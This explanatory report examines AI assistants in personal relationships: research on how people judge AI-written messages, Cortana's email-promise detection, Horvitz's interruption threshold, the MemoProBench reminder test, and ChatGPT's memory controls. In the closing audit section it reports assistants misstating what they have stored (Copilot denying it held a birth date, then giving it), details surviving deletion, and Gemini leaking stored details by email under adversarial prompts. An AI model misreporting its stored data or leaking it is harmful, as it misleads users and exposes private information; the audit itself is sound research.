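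On a scale from 1 to 7, the average objection was 4.02 to help from AI and 3.78 to help from strangers. Both are close to the midpoint of 4, so people were not strongly against help in general. They objected more when an activity called for sincere effort or depended on personal judgement, but these correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.27). Objections to AI help correlated much more strongly with objections to human help (0.81). For advice on financial goals, participants objected slightly less to AI than to strangers (3.00 against 3.39), although only 10 to 16 people rated each activity.

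The same three researchers also ran an experiment in which 208 people imagined a close friend who had written a message alone, with AI, or with another person's help. Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that participants thought a friend who used AI had made less effort than one who wrote alone.

Participants reacted badly to human help too. According to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023), their ratings of effort, satisfaction with the friendship, uncertainty about it, and the appropriateness of the help didn't differ significantly between AI and human help. An experiment of this size could miss a modest difference. Still, the result fits the high correlation in the survey and suggests that people mostly object to delegating, whether to a person or a machine. The researchers concluded,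 in a passage quoted in Vice's *Your Friends Will Hate You If You Use AI to Write Texts*, that people distinguish "internal and external effort".

The largest set of experiments is British. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports five studies with 3,649 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They examined how people see someone who hands a task to AI, and whether it matters how social the task is.

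*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, the University of Kent's page about its own project, reports that people judged the use of AI for social tasks harshly but were far less critical of using it for practical ones such as writing code or organising schedules. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, explains that observers infer not only that the person is lazy, but also that they care less about the task and what it represents. This supports the claim that people treat personal effort as evidence of caring, at least when AI does the social task itself.

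These studies probably overstate the damage to an established friendship. Participants judged someone they had only read about, and the researchers drew their attention to the machine's help. A real guest may remember that the host sat with her in hospital last year, so one message drafted by an assistant would change her opinion less. A new acquaintance knows less about the host and might react more like the participants.

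### Evidence from real exchanges

Results from actual conversations are more mixed. Battisti summarises a 2023 study by Hohenstein and colleagues in which people could use replies suggested by an algorithm. The suggestions made communication faster and its language more positive, and conversation partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using the suggestions.

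Many people already use AI for help with their relationships. In a January 2024 survey that Battisti cites, 33% of American men aged 18 to 34 and 14% of women that age had used ChatGPT for relationship advice. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected people's accounts from 2023 to 2026 of using AI to write apologies, soften reproaches or interpret a partner's ambiguous messages. They call this a "covert triad" because the couple experience a relationship between two people while a third participant does some of the work. People who write about this may not be typical, and their accounts can't show how the average partner would react.

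Recipients may also misjudge how much effort the sender made. Ohio State University's *Researcher Spotlight* describes a finding that people often work harder on refining an AI-assisted message than on writing one alone. The recipient can't see that work, so a host who spent half an hour correcting a draft looks the same as one who sent it at once.

*Can an app improve your romantic relationship?* (University of Rochester, 2023) describes couples who together used an app that gave them daily prompts. After a month, they reported healthier and stronger relationships. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because a psychologist at the university helped develop the app and couples who try one may expect it to work. But it suggests that prompting needn't spoil affection when both partners know about it.

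### Whether a reminder is itself a sign of care

Most of this research concerns AI that helps to write the message, whereas the host may only want to be reminded to ring. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how people value a greeting that software prompted with one that the sender remembered unaided. Birthday greetings would be an obvious thing to study, since Facebook has notified people of their friends' birthdays for many years. Wei and colleagues mention automatic birthday reminders as an example of technology saving people effort, but did not test them.

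Researchers could easily test this by showing everyone the same birthday message and varying whether they say that the friend remembered the date, that the friend had put it in a diary, that a phone brought it up unasked, or that an AI wrote the message. Claessens and colleagues found little objection to using AI for schedules, which suggests that people would judge the diary message to be nearly as kind as the remembered one. That is a guess, because a bereaved person may see organising a schedule and remembering their loss as quite different tasks.

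Knauss's defence of the calendar is strongest when the person made the entry themselves. Someone who writes a friend's birthday in a new diary every January has thought about the friend at least once and decided that the date matters, so the reminder can be evidence of caring.

An always-on assistant can remove this evidence, because it can find the date without the user doing anything. A host who tells it "remind me to ring her every couple of weeks" has shown some care before the first call, but if the assistant finds the funeral in the calendar and suggests a call, the host hasn't shown any yet. The host can still show a lot of care afterwards, for example by talking to her on the phone for an hour when a two-line text would have cleared the notification.

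Once everyone has an assistant that reminds them of birthdays, the recipient learns very little from a birthday greeting on the right day. A missing greeting might hurt more than it does now, because "I forgot" would no longer be a believable excuse. People would then probably pay more attention to what a reminder doesn't supply, such as whether the greeting mentions something only a friend would know.

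### Whether to tell the recipient

The sender and the recipient have different interests in whether AI help is disclosed. The experiments suggest that a sender who admits to AI help with a personal message will often be judged less favorably. The recipient may want to know, because the help affects what the message reveals about the sender. Keeping quiet is also risky, since the mere suspicion of AI use lowered people's ratings of each other in the study by Hohenstein and colleagues.

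Telling the recipient that a machine helped doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Battisti compares Jamie with a student who hides cheat sheets in an exam. Hiding them is wrong, but the main wrong is the unfair advantage, which would remain if the student used them openly. Similarly, a host who admits that software wrote the condolence note has been honest, but a guest who wanted the host's own words still hasn't received them.

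It would be odd to require people to disclose every reminder. People don't usually begin a birthday call by explaining that they looked at a calendar, and friends don't normally assume that they remembered without one. A reasonable rule is to disclose help when the recipient would otherwise draw a false conclusion that matters to them. This covers a letter of sympathy that an assistant mostly wrote, but not a corrected spelling or a reminder to call. The person who had help should also tell the truth if the recipient asks.

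Disclosing a machine's prompt may work well as an affectionate joke between partners who both find it funny, as in "my phone told me to say I love you", but a similar disclosure would be a terrible way to open a condolence call.

Apart from who wrote the words, the guest may also care that the assistant keeps a record of her father's death, which it needs in order to remind the host. She might dislike the record even if she is glad of the call. Neither Liu's experiment nor the British studies covered this.

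### What the host can hand over

For the dinner, the answer depends on the type of kindness as well as on how much the assistant does. The allergic guest mainly needs food that won't make her ill. If the host cooks, a reminder is enough, and having the assistant order her meal isn't disrespectful if the order is right. The same goes for the religious diet. Sending the invitations is much like organising a schedule, so few guests are likely to mind the assistant doing it, although they would still welcome a personal line from the host.

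If the assistant arranged a courier for the borrowed book, the friend would get it back but might wonder why the host didn't want to hand it over on Saturday.

The clinic drive is harder to classify. If the host is busy and the assistant books a taxi, the neighbour still gets to the appointment, which matters most. But after months of Thursday drives, the neighbour may also value the company, and a taxi booked without a word could feel like the end of an arrangement between friends. The host should at least ring to explain.

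The host can delegate least in the case of the bereavement. A reminder to ring seems fine, especially if the host asked for it, because the host still has to make the call and listen. A complete draft of a note is riskier, because the guest would probably value the note less if she knew the assistant had drafted it, and the host may stop thinking about her once the text looks good enough to send. But a draft may help someone who would otherwise be too afraid of saying the wrong thing to write at all, and a clumsy draft that the host rewrites is better than sending nothing.

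The assistant could instead ask the host what they remember about the guest's father, or what the guest has said about him since the funeral, and leave the writing to the host. Battisti accepts this kind of help when it comes from a friend whose questions lead Jamie to understand the quarrel. Writing the note this way takes the host longer than approving a draft, but the note is the host's own.

If the assistant writes and sends the note by itself, the guest receives sympathy that the host may not know about. When she thanks the host on Saturday, the host will have to admit that the assistant sent the note or pretend otherwise.

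## Microsoft's LookOut and Cortana: finding promises in email and deciding when to speak

In February 2017 Microsoft released a feature that let its assistant, Cortana, search the emails people sent for promises such as "I'll send it by Friday" and suggest reminders to keep them. Today's always-on assistants have better language models than Cortana had, but they still have to recognise a promise and then decide whether to mention it.

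### Promises in sent email

Microsoft first gave the feature to testers. *Cortana Gets Better at Helping You Manage Your Busy Schedule* (2016) credits the idea to the company's research arm, and *Cortana reminds you of the important stuff* (2017) describes the public version. If a promise had a deadline, Cortana notified the user beforehand. Other suggestions appeared on Cortana's home screen. Each reminder could link to the email it came from, so the user could check what they had said. Microsoft's examples included a report for the boss and cinema tickets for a date.

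The feature started in the United States and covered Outlook.com and Office 365 accounts that the user had connected. Users had to consent to Cortana reading their communications. Windows Report's *Cortana now scans your emails to create reminders* says the scan ran locally.

Azarbonyad, Sim and White (2019), working at Microsoft, explain in *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email* how such a detector works and where it fails. They count a sentence as a commitment if the sender promises to do something that could go on a to-do list or deserve a reminder. Paid annotators applied this definition to sentences from two collections of company email, one from the energy company Enron and the other from a defunct technology company that researchers call Avocado. At least two annotators judged each sentence.

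The researchers then trained a simple statistical model on runs of one to three words. In the Enron emails, the phrases that most strongly indicated a promise included "I will", "I'll", "let you know" and "call you". The model worked fairly well when it was trained and tested on the same company's email. On Enron, it found 77% of the promises, and 80% of the sentences it flagged were promises. On Avocado, the figures were 81% and 82%.

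Each model did much worse on the other company's email. The paper measures performance with a score called AUC, roughly the chance that a model ranks a random promise above a random ordinary sentence. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models scored 0.88 and 0.86 on email from the company they had learned from, but 0.67 and 0.58 on the other company's.

Part of the reason is vocabulary. Enron's staff wrote about gas and Houston, and a second simple model could usually identify which company a sentence came from by its words. A detector trained on Enron therefore partly learns how Enron's managers talked about their business, which doesn't help it with other companies' email. Promises also made up about 5% of the Enron sentences but 34% of the Avocado sentences, because the researchers had picked Avocado sentences that an earlier model had flagged as likely promises. A detector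 tends to flag too many sentences if promises were common in its training data, and too few if they were rare.

Azarbonyad and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving more weight to training sentences that resembled the other company's email raised the scores from 0.67 to 0.74 and from 0.58 to 0.71. Their best method trained a neural network to recognise promises while making it worse at identifying which company a sentence came from. It reached 0.79 and 0.72, still well below the scores within one company. It also needed labelled sentences from the new company, and few users would label thousands of their own sentences.

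Both collections are office email, so the results probably overstate how well a detector would work on messages between friends. It could recognize "I'll bring your book on Saturday" because that resembles an office promise, but it might miss "Your book is by my front door," which implies a promise without using any of the usual phrases.

### Why half the reminders can be false

Few emails contain promises, so even a good detector will often give false reminders. Suppose someone sends 100 emails, 5 of which contain a promise. A detector that finds 80% of promises will find 4. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 95 emails, it will produce about 5 false reminders. The user will get about 9 reminders, more than half of them false.

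The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, but a realistic one. Figures from Azarbonyad and colleagues imply that their Enron detector wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary sentences and their Avocado detector about 9%. When the Avocado detector flagged a sentence as a promise, it was right 82% of the time, but only because a third of its test sentences were promises. If one sentence in twenty were a promise, it would be right about 31% of the time.

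A designer can make the detector stricter, so that it gives a false reminder for only about one in 100 ordinary emails, but it would then miss more promises.

### Promises that a detector misreads

People also disagree about what counts as a promise. For the 2008 study *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think*, Lampert, Dale and Paris had three annotators label Enron emails. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.54 on commitments at first. Their score rose to 0.74 with clearer guidance on conditional and indirect promises, and to 0.78 when they judged whole messages instead of single sentences. The researchers concluded that no objective standard exists for testing a detector, and that tools have to adapt to each user and the people that user writes to.

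Politeness causes many of the disagreements. "Let me know if you have any questions" is phrased as a request and may imply an offer of help, but people mostly write it out of habit. "I'll let you know" may be a real promise or a way of saying no, although "let you know" was one of the strongest signs of a promise in the Enron data.

Jokes can cause worse errors. Suppose the guest with the peanut allergy teases the host about nearly killing her with satay, and the host replies, "I'll finish the job on Saturday." A detector that relies on wording would schedule a reminder, because the reply has a speaker, an action and a deadline.

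A detector can also get the details of a real promise wrong. Lampert and colleagues give the example of a manager who writes that an assistant will send someone an updated biography. This commits the assistant, so reminding the manager to send it would be a mistake, though a reminder to check might be useful. Other promises are conditional, such as "I'll drive you if the buses are on strike". People also state the same promise twice in one email, which can produce two reminders.

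A promise found in email may also have been kept or dropped since. The host may have promised the book in March and handed it over in April, or the friend may have told the host to keep it. If this happened in person, the promise still looks open in the email. An assistant could look for later messages about the book, but finding none doesn't mean the promise is still open.

Commitments are hardest to find when nobody puts them into words. The neighbour might once have asked "Could you take me on Thursday?" and the host might have answered "Of course!" The answer is a promise, but a detector that reads one sentence at a time can't tell what the host promised. After a few months, neither of them mentions the drive. An assistant could infer it from the calendar, but a regular pattern doesn't show whether the host feels bound by it. Someone who has given a colleague a lift five times may not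 want software to treat a sixth as an obligation.

Some promises are not to do something. The host may have told the bereaved guest that nobody will bring up her father at dinner. Lampert and colleagues note that requests not to act create obligations even though they don't belong on a task list. A reminder about such a promise could break it if the guests heard the reminder.

### What became of Cortana's feature

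Microsoft later included these suggestions in a daily Briefing email, which it said would draw attention to pending requests and commitments. A writer who received the email thought it was moderately useful. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Pauses Daily Viva Briefing Messages* (2022) reports that Cortana scanned messages for key words and phrases, and that the email sometimes reminded the writer of a forgotten task.

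Microsoft paused the Briefing email in January 2023, saying it wanted to make the content more personal. According to Microsoft's *End of support for Cortana*, the company retired the standalone Cortana app in Windows that spring. The suggestions continued in Viva Insights, a product about work habits, until Microsoft's *Viva Insights* (2024) announced that its suggested tasks would no longer include commitments and requests from email and chat. The notice gave no reason, so the feature's end is weak evidence about whether people found it useful.

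The idea has since come back. UC Today's *The End of Inbox Overload?* describes an April 2026 update that lets Copilot, Microsoft's current assistant, sort email and draft follow-ups without being prompted. Smaller companies also sell promise detectors. Foroudian's *Cunplo tracks email commitments* (2026) reports on one that finds promises and due dates in Gmail and Outlook but treats each as a suggestion until the user approves it. This keeps wrongly detected promises off the list, but the user has to review every suggestion.

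Language models remove several of the old difficulties. They can read a whole thread, so they can connect "Of course!" to the question it answers and usually recognise a joke about satay. They also don't need thousands of labelled sentences from each new company. If a model found 95% of promises and wrongly flagged 1% of other emails, the 100 emails would produce 4.75 true reminders and 0.95 false ones, so five in six reminders would be right.

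Those rates are only an illustration, and no model can read what people settled in person. Even with better detection, a reminder about a real promise is a nuisance if the user was about to keep it.

### When an interruption is worth it

The standard way of thinking about when an assistant should speak comes from LookOut, an experimental add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to show how software could weigh the value of helping someone against the bother of interrupting them.

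When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In one mode, an animated character asked the question, and users could tell it to go away.

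There are four possible outcomes, since the software either speaks or stays silent and the user either wants help or doesn't. Horvitz assigns a value to each, but the decision depends on only two differences:

- B is the benefit of a needed interruption, meaning how much better speaking is than silence when the user wants help.
- C is the cost of a needless interruption, meaning how much worse speaking is than silence when the user doesn't want help.

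Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Speaking gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it beats silence when

pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + B).

If C is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.1. At that probability, one reminder in ten is useful and gains the user 9, while the other nine lose 1 each, so the user breaks even. If the user is concentrating and an interruption does more harm, so that C is 3, the threshold rises to 3/12, or 0.25. Horvitz notes that being in a hurry can lower the threshold, because a rushed user may lose more by missing out on help.

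In the example of the 100 emails, about 46% of the reminders concern real promises. That is well above both thresholds, but the thresholds apply to p, the probability that the user needs the reminder, which is lower because people remember many of their promises unaided. If this user would forget one promise in five, only about 9% of the reminders are needed, just below the lower threshold of 0.1. Even with a perfect detector, only 20% would be needed, which is enough when an interruption costs 1 but too little when it costs 3. An assistant therefore needs some idea of which promises its user tends to forget, and it can learn little about that from the wording of an email.

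Asking first is useful because an unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action. Suppose booking a courier for the borrowed book gains 9 if the host wants it and loses 9 if not. Asking first gains only 6 if the host wants the courier, because the host has to answer, but loses only 1 if not. The assistant should then stay silent if the probability that the host wants the courier is below about 0.14, ask if it is between 0.14 and 0.73, and book without asking if it is above 0.73.

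Horvitz also studied timing by recording how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut could use this to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a "courteous butler", so if the user didn't answer a question, it waited a while, apologised and disappeared.

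### The peanut allergy and the borrowed book

The two dinner reminders need very different thresholds. The numbers below are invented, but any sensible numbers would rank the two facts in the same order.

| Reminder | Cost if needless (C) | Benefit if needed (B) | Speak when the chance of need exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest can't eat peanuts | 1 | 999 | 0.001 |
| Return the friend's book | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

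Suppose there is a 5% chance that the host has forgotten the peanut allergy and the same chance that the host has forgotten the book. The assistant should mention the allergy but not the book. A single probability threshold for speaking would get one of these wrong, because a threshold low enough for the allergy would also produce many reminders about minor things like books and umbrellas.

This doesn't justify mentioning the peanuts every hour. Once the host has read the first reminder, the chance that they need another drops sharply, and it rises again only if something changes, such as the host adding satay sauce to the shopping list. People also learn to ignore frequent warnings, which makes the one that matters less useful. The simple formula leaves out this effect because it treats each interruption separately.

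It also leaves open whose benefits and harms count. Horvitz wrote about value to the user, which makes sense for a calendar. But a reminder about a guest's allergy mostly benefits the guest. If the assistant counted only the host's embarrassment at making someone ill, it would set the threshold for speaking too high. Speaking can also hurt guests, as when a kitchen speaker mentions a bereavement at the table.

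The benefit of a reminder also grows as people come to rely on the assistant, because they are then worse off if it fails to remind them. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, expects a new excuse to become common: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me."

### MemoProBench: a test of when to speak

Horvitz's software had to judge one open email at a time. An always-on assistant may have a year of memories about its user, nearly all irrelevant at any given moment. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MemoProBench, a test of whether AI models can handle so many mostly irrelevant memories. Most of the researchers work at Meta.

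The model gets a video filmed from the user's point of view, as if through smart glasses, and access to a year of written memories, but no question. In one clip, the user looks at caffeine tablets. The memories show that caffeine pills left the user wired for hours a week earlier, so the model should suggest tea or a small coffee instead. The videos are real, but the researchers used AI to write the memories, which run to about 618,000 tokens (pieces of words) per person. On average, 0.19% of that text is relevant.

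Each of the 800 test clips has one period, checked by human reviewers, in which a reminder would be useful. The model passes a clip only if it speaks exactly once, during that period or within two seconds of its end, and another AI model judges what it said to be sensible. Extra reminders fail the clip even if one of them was perfect, because, the researchers argue, someone who hears a correct reminder three times has been interrupted twice for nothing. They also made 150 clips from which they removed the relevant memory, so the model should stay silent throughout.

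Ordinary methods did badly. The best result was 15.0%, from Claude Sonnet 5 with a search system that fetched memories related to the scene. Models given as much of the history as would fit scored at most 6.1%. One of these, GPT-5.3-Chat, gave the right reminder at the right time in 83.9% of clips, but it passed none because it spoke more than once in 99.9% of them.

To find out what was going wrong, the researchers varied the help they gave GPT-5.3-Chat on 150 clips. They supplied either the correct memories or ordinary search results, either only at the right time or throughout the clip.

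| What GPT-5.3-Chat received | Only at the right time | Throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|
| The correct memories | 96% | 38% |
| Search results | 15.3% | 8% |

So the model could write a good reminder almost every time if somebody else chose the memory and the moment, but its own timing was poor. The useful period covers about a third of a clip on average, so a system that had the right reminder and gave it once at a random moment would pass roughly a third of the time. GPT-5.3-Chat did only slightly better when it chose its own moment.

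In MemoProAgent, the researchers' own system, the model first names the objects the user is dealing with, and the system searches for memories connected to them. A second call to a language model then filters out memories that don't justify an interruption, including those about matters the user has already resolved. If any remain, the first model receives a short version of them and decides whether to speak. The system raised the pass rate of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, from 7.0% with ordinary search to 37.5%. GPT-5.3-Chat reached 38% with the same system.

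Further training brought the Qwen version to 42.4%. It found the right reminder no more often than before, but it repeated itself less. It spoke in 14.0% of the clips where it should have stayed silent, compared with 77.3% for the same model with ordinary search.

The system's record of what it had already said mattered most. Hiding this record lowered the pass rate in a smaller test from 37.3% to 8.0%. Removing the filter lowered the pass rate by 13.3 percentage points.

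These scores are too low for an assistant that speaks aloud all day, although newer models may do better. They also don't measure usefulness directly, because the test treats every failure alike. Repeating a reminder about peanuts counts as badly as never giving one, though any host would prefer the repeat. The training has a similar flaw. It gives the model one point for a correct reminder or correct silence and takes one away for anything else, which makes B and C equal. By Horvitz's formula, that trains the model to speak only when a reminder is more likely than not to be right. That threshold is reasonable for a reminder to return a borrowed book, but far too cautious for one about a food allergy.

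MemoProBench also includes little evidence about commitments to friends, since its clips mostly show people in kitchens, in shops or on the way somewhere. MemoProAgent searches by the objects in view, so a system like it might warn the host who picks up a jar of peanut butter, or mention the friend's book when the host walks past it on the way out. It would help less with ringing the guest who lost her father, since no object prompts that call.

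## ChatGPT's memory: how it is made and what the user can see and delete

The models in MemoProBench received a year of ready-made memories, but a commercial assistant has to build its own from what people type, and its user may later want to correct or remove some. Since 2024, OpenAI has twice changed how ChatGPT builds its memories, and outside researchers have tested what users can see and delete. Their results also matter for OpenAI's dots, always-on assistants that build on such memory.

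### From a list of notes to a written profile

In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI released in April 2024, the model wrote short notes during conversations. If a user typed "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", the model added a note to a list that it could use in later conversations. The user could open the list and delete any item. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current version, compares the old system to someone who took a few notes but forgot everything else. The notes also became outdated, so in September the list would still describe the Singapore trip as upcoming.

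ChatGPT had created nearly all the memories in Dash's collection unprompted, so The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* is incomplete when it describes these notes as things users had explicitly told ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI says the system relied on strong cues, which evidently didn't have to be requests.

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to use past chats as well as its list of saved notes. It used the first version of "dreaming", OpenAI's name for a background process that writes memories from a user's chat history. A user who mentioned being vegetarian while asking about something else no longer had to tell ChatGPT to remember it. OpenAI kept the saved notes because dreaming wasn't good enough to work alone.

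The third version, which OpenAI launched on 4 June 2026, relies mainly on dreaming. It works roughly like this:

1. The user chats as usual, without marking anything as worth keeping.
2. In the background, the process goes over many conversations together and writes an account of the user. The Decoder describes it as continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.
3. The process revises the account as time passes. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".
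4. In a later conversation, ChatGPT looks for relevant information when this is likely to improve the answer. It may also use what it finds in a web search, for example by adding the user's diet to a search for restaurants.

The last step comes from OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, which also lists the sources ChatGPT can draw on. Depending on the user's plan and country, these include files the user has stored with ChatGPT and content from connected apps such as Gmail. A friend's email can therefore contribute to ChatGPT's memory of a user, even if the user never mentioned that friend in a chat.

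The new version went first to paying users in the United States. OpenAI says it could extend dreaming to free users because it had cut the computing power required to about a fifth. Where the option is available, users can go back to the old list.

### How often the memory works

OpenAI compared the three versions on three kinds of task, using ChatGPT's paid plans.

One test measures whether ChatGPT recalls a fact about the user that the answer depends on. In OpenAI's illustration, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check what fits. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a compatible part.

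A second test measures whether ChatGPT follows preferences and constraints. If a user has said "I'm vegetarian" and later asks for meal ideas, the ideas should be vegetarian.

The third test uses prompts whose right answer changes over time. In OpenAI's example, a user who is back in California asks for a takeaway that is still open. Working from a stale memory, ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore.

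The scores below come from The Decoder, except the 2025 score for preferences, which comes from razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*. The Decoder gives no 2024 score for staying current.

| Test | Saved notes (2024) | Notes and early dreaming (2025) | Current dreaming (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences and constraints | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
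| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements, but ChatGPT still fails 17% of the recall tests, 29% of the tests on preferences and 25% of the tests on staying current.

A 29% failure rate is irritating for a vegetarian, but the failures are easy to notice. Many ordinary dinner suggestions contain meat or fish, so the user sees chicken in a suggestion and asks for another.

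An allergy is different because most dinners contain no peanuts anyway. If ChatGPT overlooks the allergy, the menu will usually be safe by luck, and the host won't notice the mistake. Suppose ChatGPT overlooked a peanut allergy 29% of the time, and one menu in ten would contain peanuts if nobody mentioned the allergy. About 3% of the menus would then contain peanuts. A host who gave one dinner a month would get a dangerous menu roughly once every three years, and after about 35 safe ones they would have little reason to keep checking.

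ChatGPT may well be more careful with allergies than with tastes, but there is no separate published score for allergies. The host can avoid most of this risk by typing "one guest can't eat peanuts" in the request, so that the answer doesn't depend on memory. Also, OpenAI's recall test measures memory of facts about the user, so it doesn't show how well ChatGPT keeps track of six guests, two of whom might have the same name.

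The score for staying current probably matters most for commitments. The host's promise to return a book, like the trip to Singapore, is a plan that becomes a past event, and ChatGPT handled such changes correctly about three times in four.

### What the memory summary leaves out

Users of the current version can open a memory summary, where they can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct it. They can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them.

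OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that can leave out less relevant details, details that don't suit a summary, and some details from sources ChatGPT doesn't list individually. OpenAI doesn't explain there what makes a detail unsuitable. If the reason is sometimes tact, the summary could omit what a user would most want to check, such as a remark about an illness.

ChatGPT may also show a list of sources under an answer, which can link to the chat, file or email that contributed to it. The user may be able to mark a source as not relevant. When ChatGPT mentions something surprising, the user can check the list to see where it came from. But the list may not include everything that shaped the answer, and it doesn't show memories that haven't yet affected an answer.

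### "Forget this" and "don't mention this again"

ChatGPT's controls do different things that are easy to confuse. Most of them remove information from one place and leave it in another.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved note, or asks ChatGPT to forget it | ChatGPT stops using the note to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log of the note for up to 30 days |
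| Deletes a chat | The chat disappears from the history | Any separate note that ChatGPT saved from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved notes |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and Memory stops | The past chats |
| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT can't read the mailbox any more | Past conversations that already used its content |

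To remove everything about the death of the guest's father, the host has to delete any saved note about it, correct the summary, and delete every chat that mentions it, including archived ones. The host also has to delete any stored file that mentions it, such as a draft of the condolence note. If the funeral also appears in an email, the host must delete the email or disconnect the whole mailbox. If the host misses any of these, the memory may come back. OpenAI warns that if a user turns Memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

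Asking ChatGPT not to mention something again is much easier, and sometimes it is what the user wants. OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction ChatGPT should follow. ChatGPT presumably has to keep some record of Stan to do this, or it couldn't recognise him. That may suit a user who has just broken up with Stan, but Stan might prefer deletion. Similarly, the host may want ChatGPT to stop raising the death in every conversation about Saturday but still consider it when suggesting music. The guest has no say in this choice, and the controls are in the host's account.

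OpenAI also says it may use some context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations", whatever the user's personalisation settings and even if memory is switched off.

The surest way to keep something out of memory is to open a temporary chat before mentioning it. Temporary chats don't create or update memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user opts out at the start. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and ChatGPT may learn from it. A host who wants help with a condolence note could open a temporary chat before asking.

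Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have controls broadly similar to ChatGPT's. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) groups the controls in all three products by how much they cover. Users can turn off memory for the whole account, remove stored items, or start a private conversation that won't contribute to memory, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat. As with ChatGPT, the user has to choose the private mode at the start, so it doesn't help someone who realises halfway through that they have said too much.

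In the free accounts that *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) examined in June and July 2026, Claude had a list of memories that users could view and delete, but Gemini showed no stored memories. Google's instructions described an option for managing memories, but it was missing from the researchers' accounts, so they could delete only the conversations.

### The FORGETMENOT audit

Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika to see whether they store more than they show and whether deletion works.

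They invented two people and gave each of them 83 personal details, on topics such as diet, income, illnesses and family. They chose unusual values so a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess. They had these people chat with the assistants and mention the details while asking for help with something else, such as an email. In this part of the study, the invented people never asked an assistant to remember anything.

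The researchers next deleted the chats but kept each assistant's separate memory. To look for the details, they read the list of memories if the assistant had one, asked a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each detail by name. They counted a detail as stored if any of these steps found it. The table gives the number of details out of 83, calculated from the researchers' percentages where they give no count.

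| Assistant | On the visible list | Found by a general question | Found by specific questions | Found by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

The list therefore showed about half of what the researchers could extract from ChatGPT. Asking ChatGPT what it remembered, which OpenAI suggests as a way to check, revealed even less. Claude stored far less, and its list was nearly complete.

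Asking specific questions didn't reveal everything either. In one case, Copilot answered that it had not stored the user's date of birth, then gave the date when prompted differently. Specific questions also help only users who already suspect what the assistant has stored.

Some of ChatGPT's unlisted details may have come from the deleted chats, if OpenAI's systems hadn't finished removing them. The audit's results would look the same if ChatGPT had a hidden store of memories. Either way, a user who relied on the list would have been wrong about what ChatGPT could reveal at that moment.

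In another part of the study, the invented people pasted in text that contained words such as "remember" and asked for help with it, such as a summary, without asking the assistant to store anything. The number of stored details rose from 33 to 54 for Copilot, from 26 to 39 for Claude, from 28 to 37 for Gemini and from 67 to 70 for ChatGPT. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in the ordinary chats, but here it stored half of them.

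All the pasted details were about the account holder, but the same thing could plausibly happen with a friend's message. The guest who wrote "remember I'm the one you nearly killed with the satay" was talking to the host. If the host pastes her email into an assistant to get help with a reply, the assistant may treat "remember" as an instruction and store her allergy. That mistake would be useful, but if the next email said "remember, nobody at work knows I'm ill", the assistant might store that private information too.

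Jarin and colleagues also showed that stored details can leave the account. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send an email by itself in their tests. When they gave it prompts meant to trigger a leak, it included the targeted detail in 31.9% of cases, and 59 of the 83 details reached an outside recipient at least once. Leaks would probably be much rarer in an ordinary user's emails, because nobody would be trying to draw the details out.

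### What remained after deletion

To test deletion, the researchers removed the chats and all the memories they could reach, waited 48 hours and asked again. After ordinary chats, 26.7% of ChatGPT's answers to specific questions still contained the correct detail. The figure was 23.8% for Copilot, 13.4% for Replika, 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. ChatGPT's answers included details it could hardly have guessed, such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of an American work visa.

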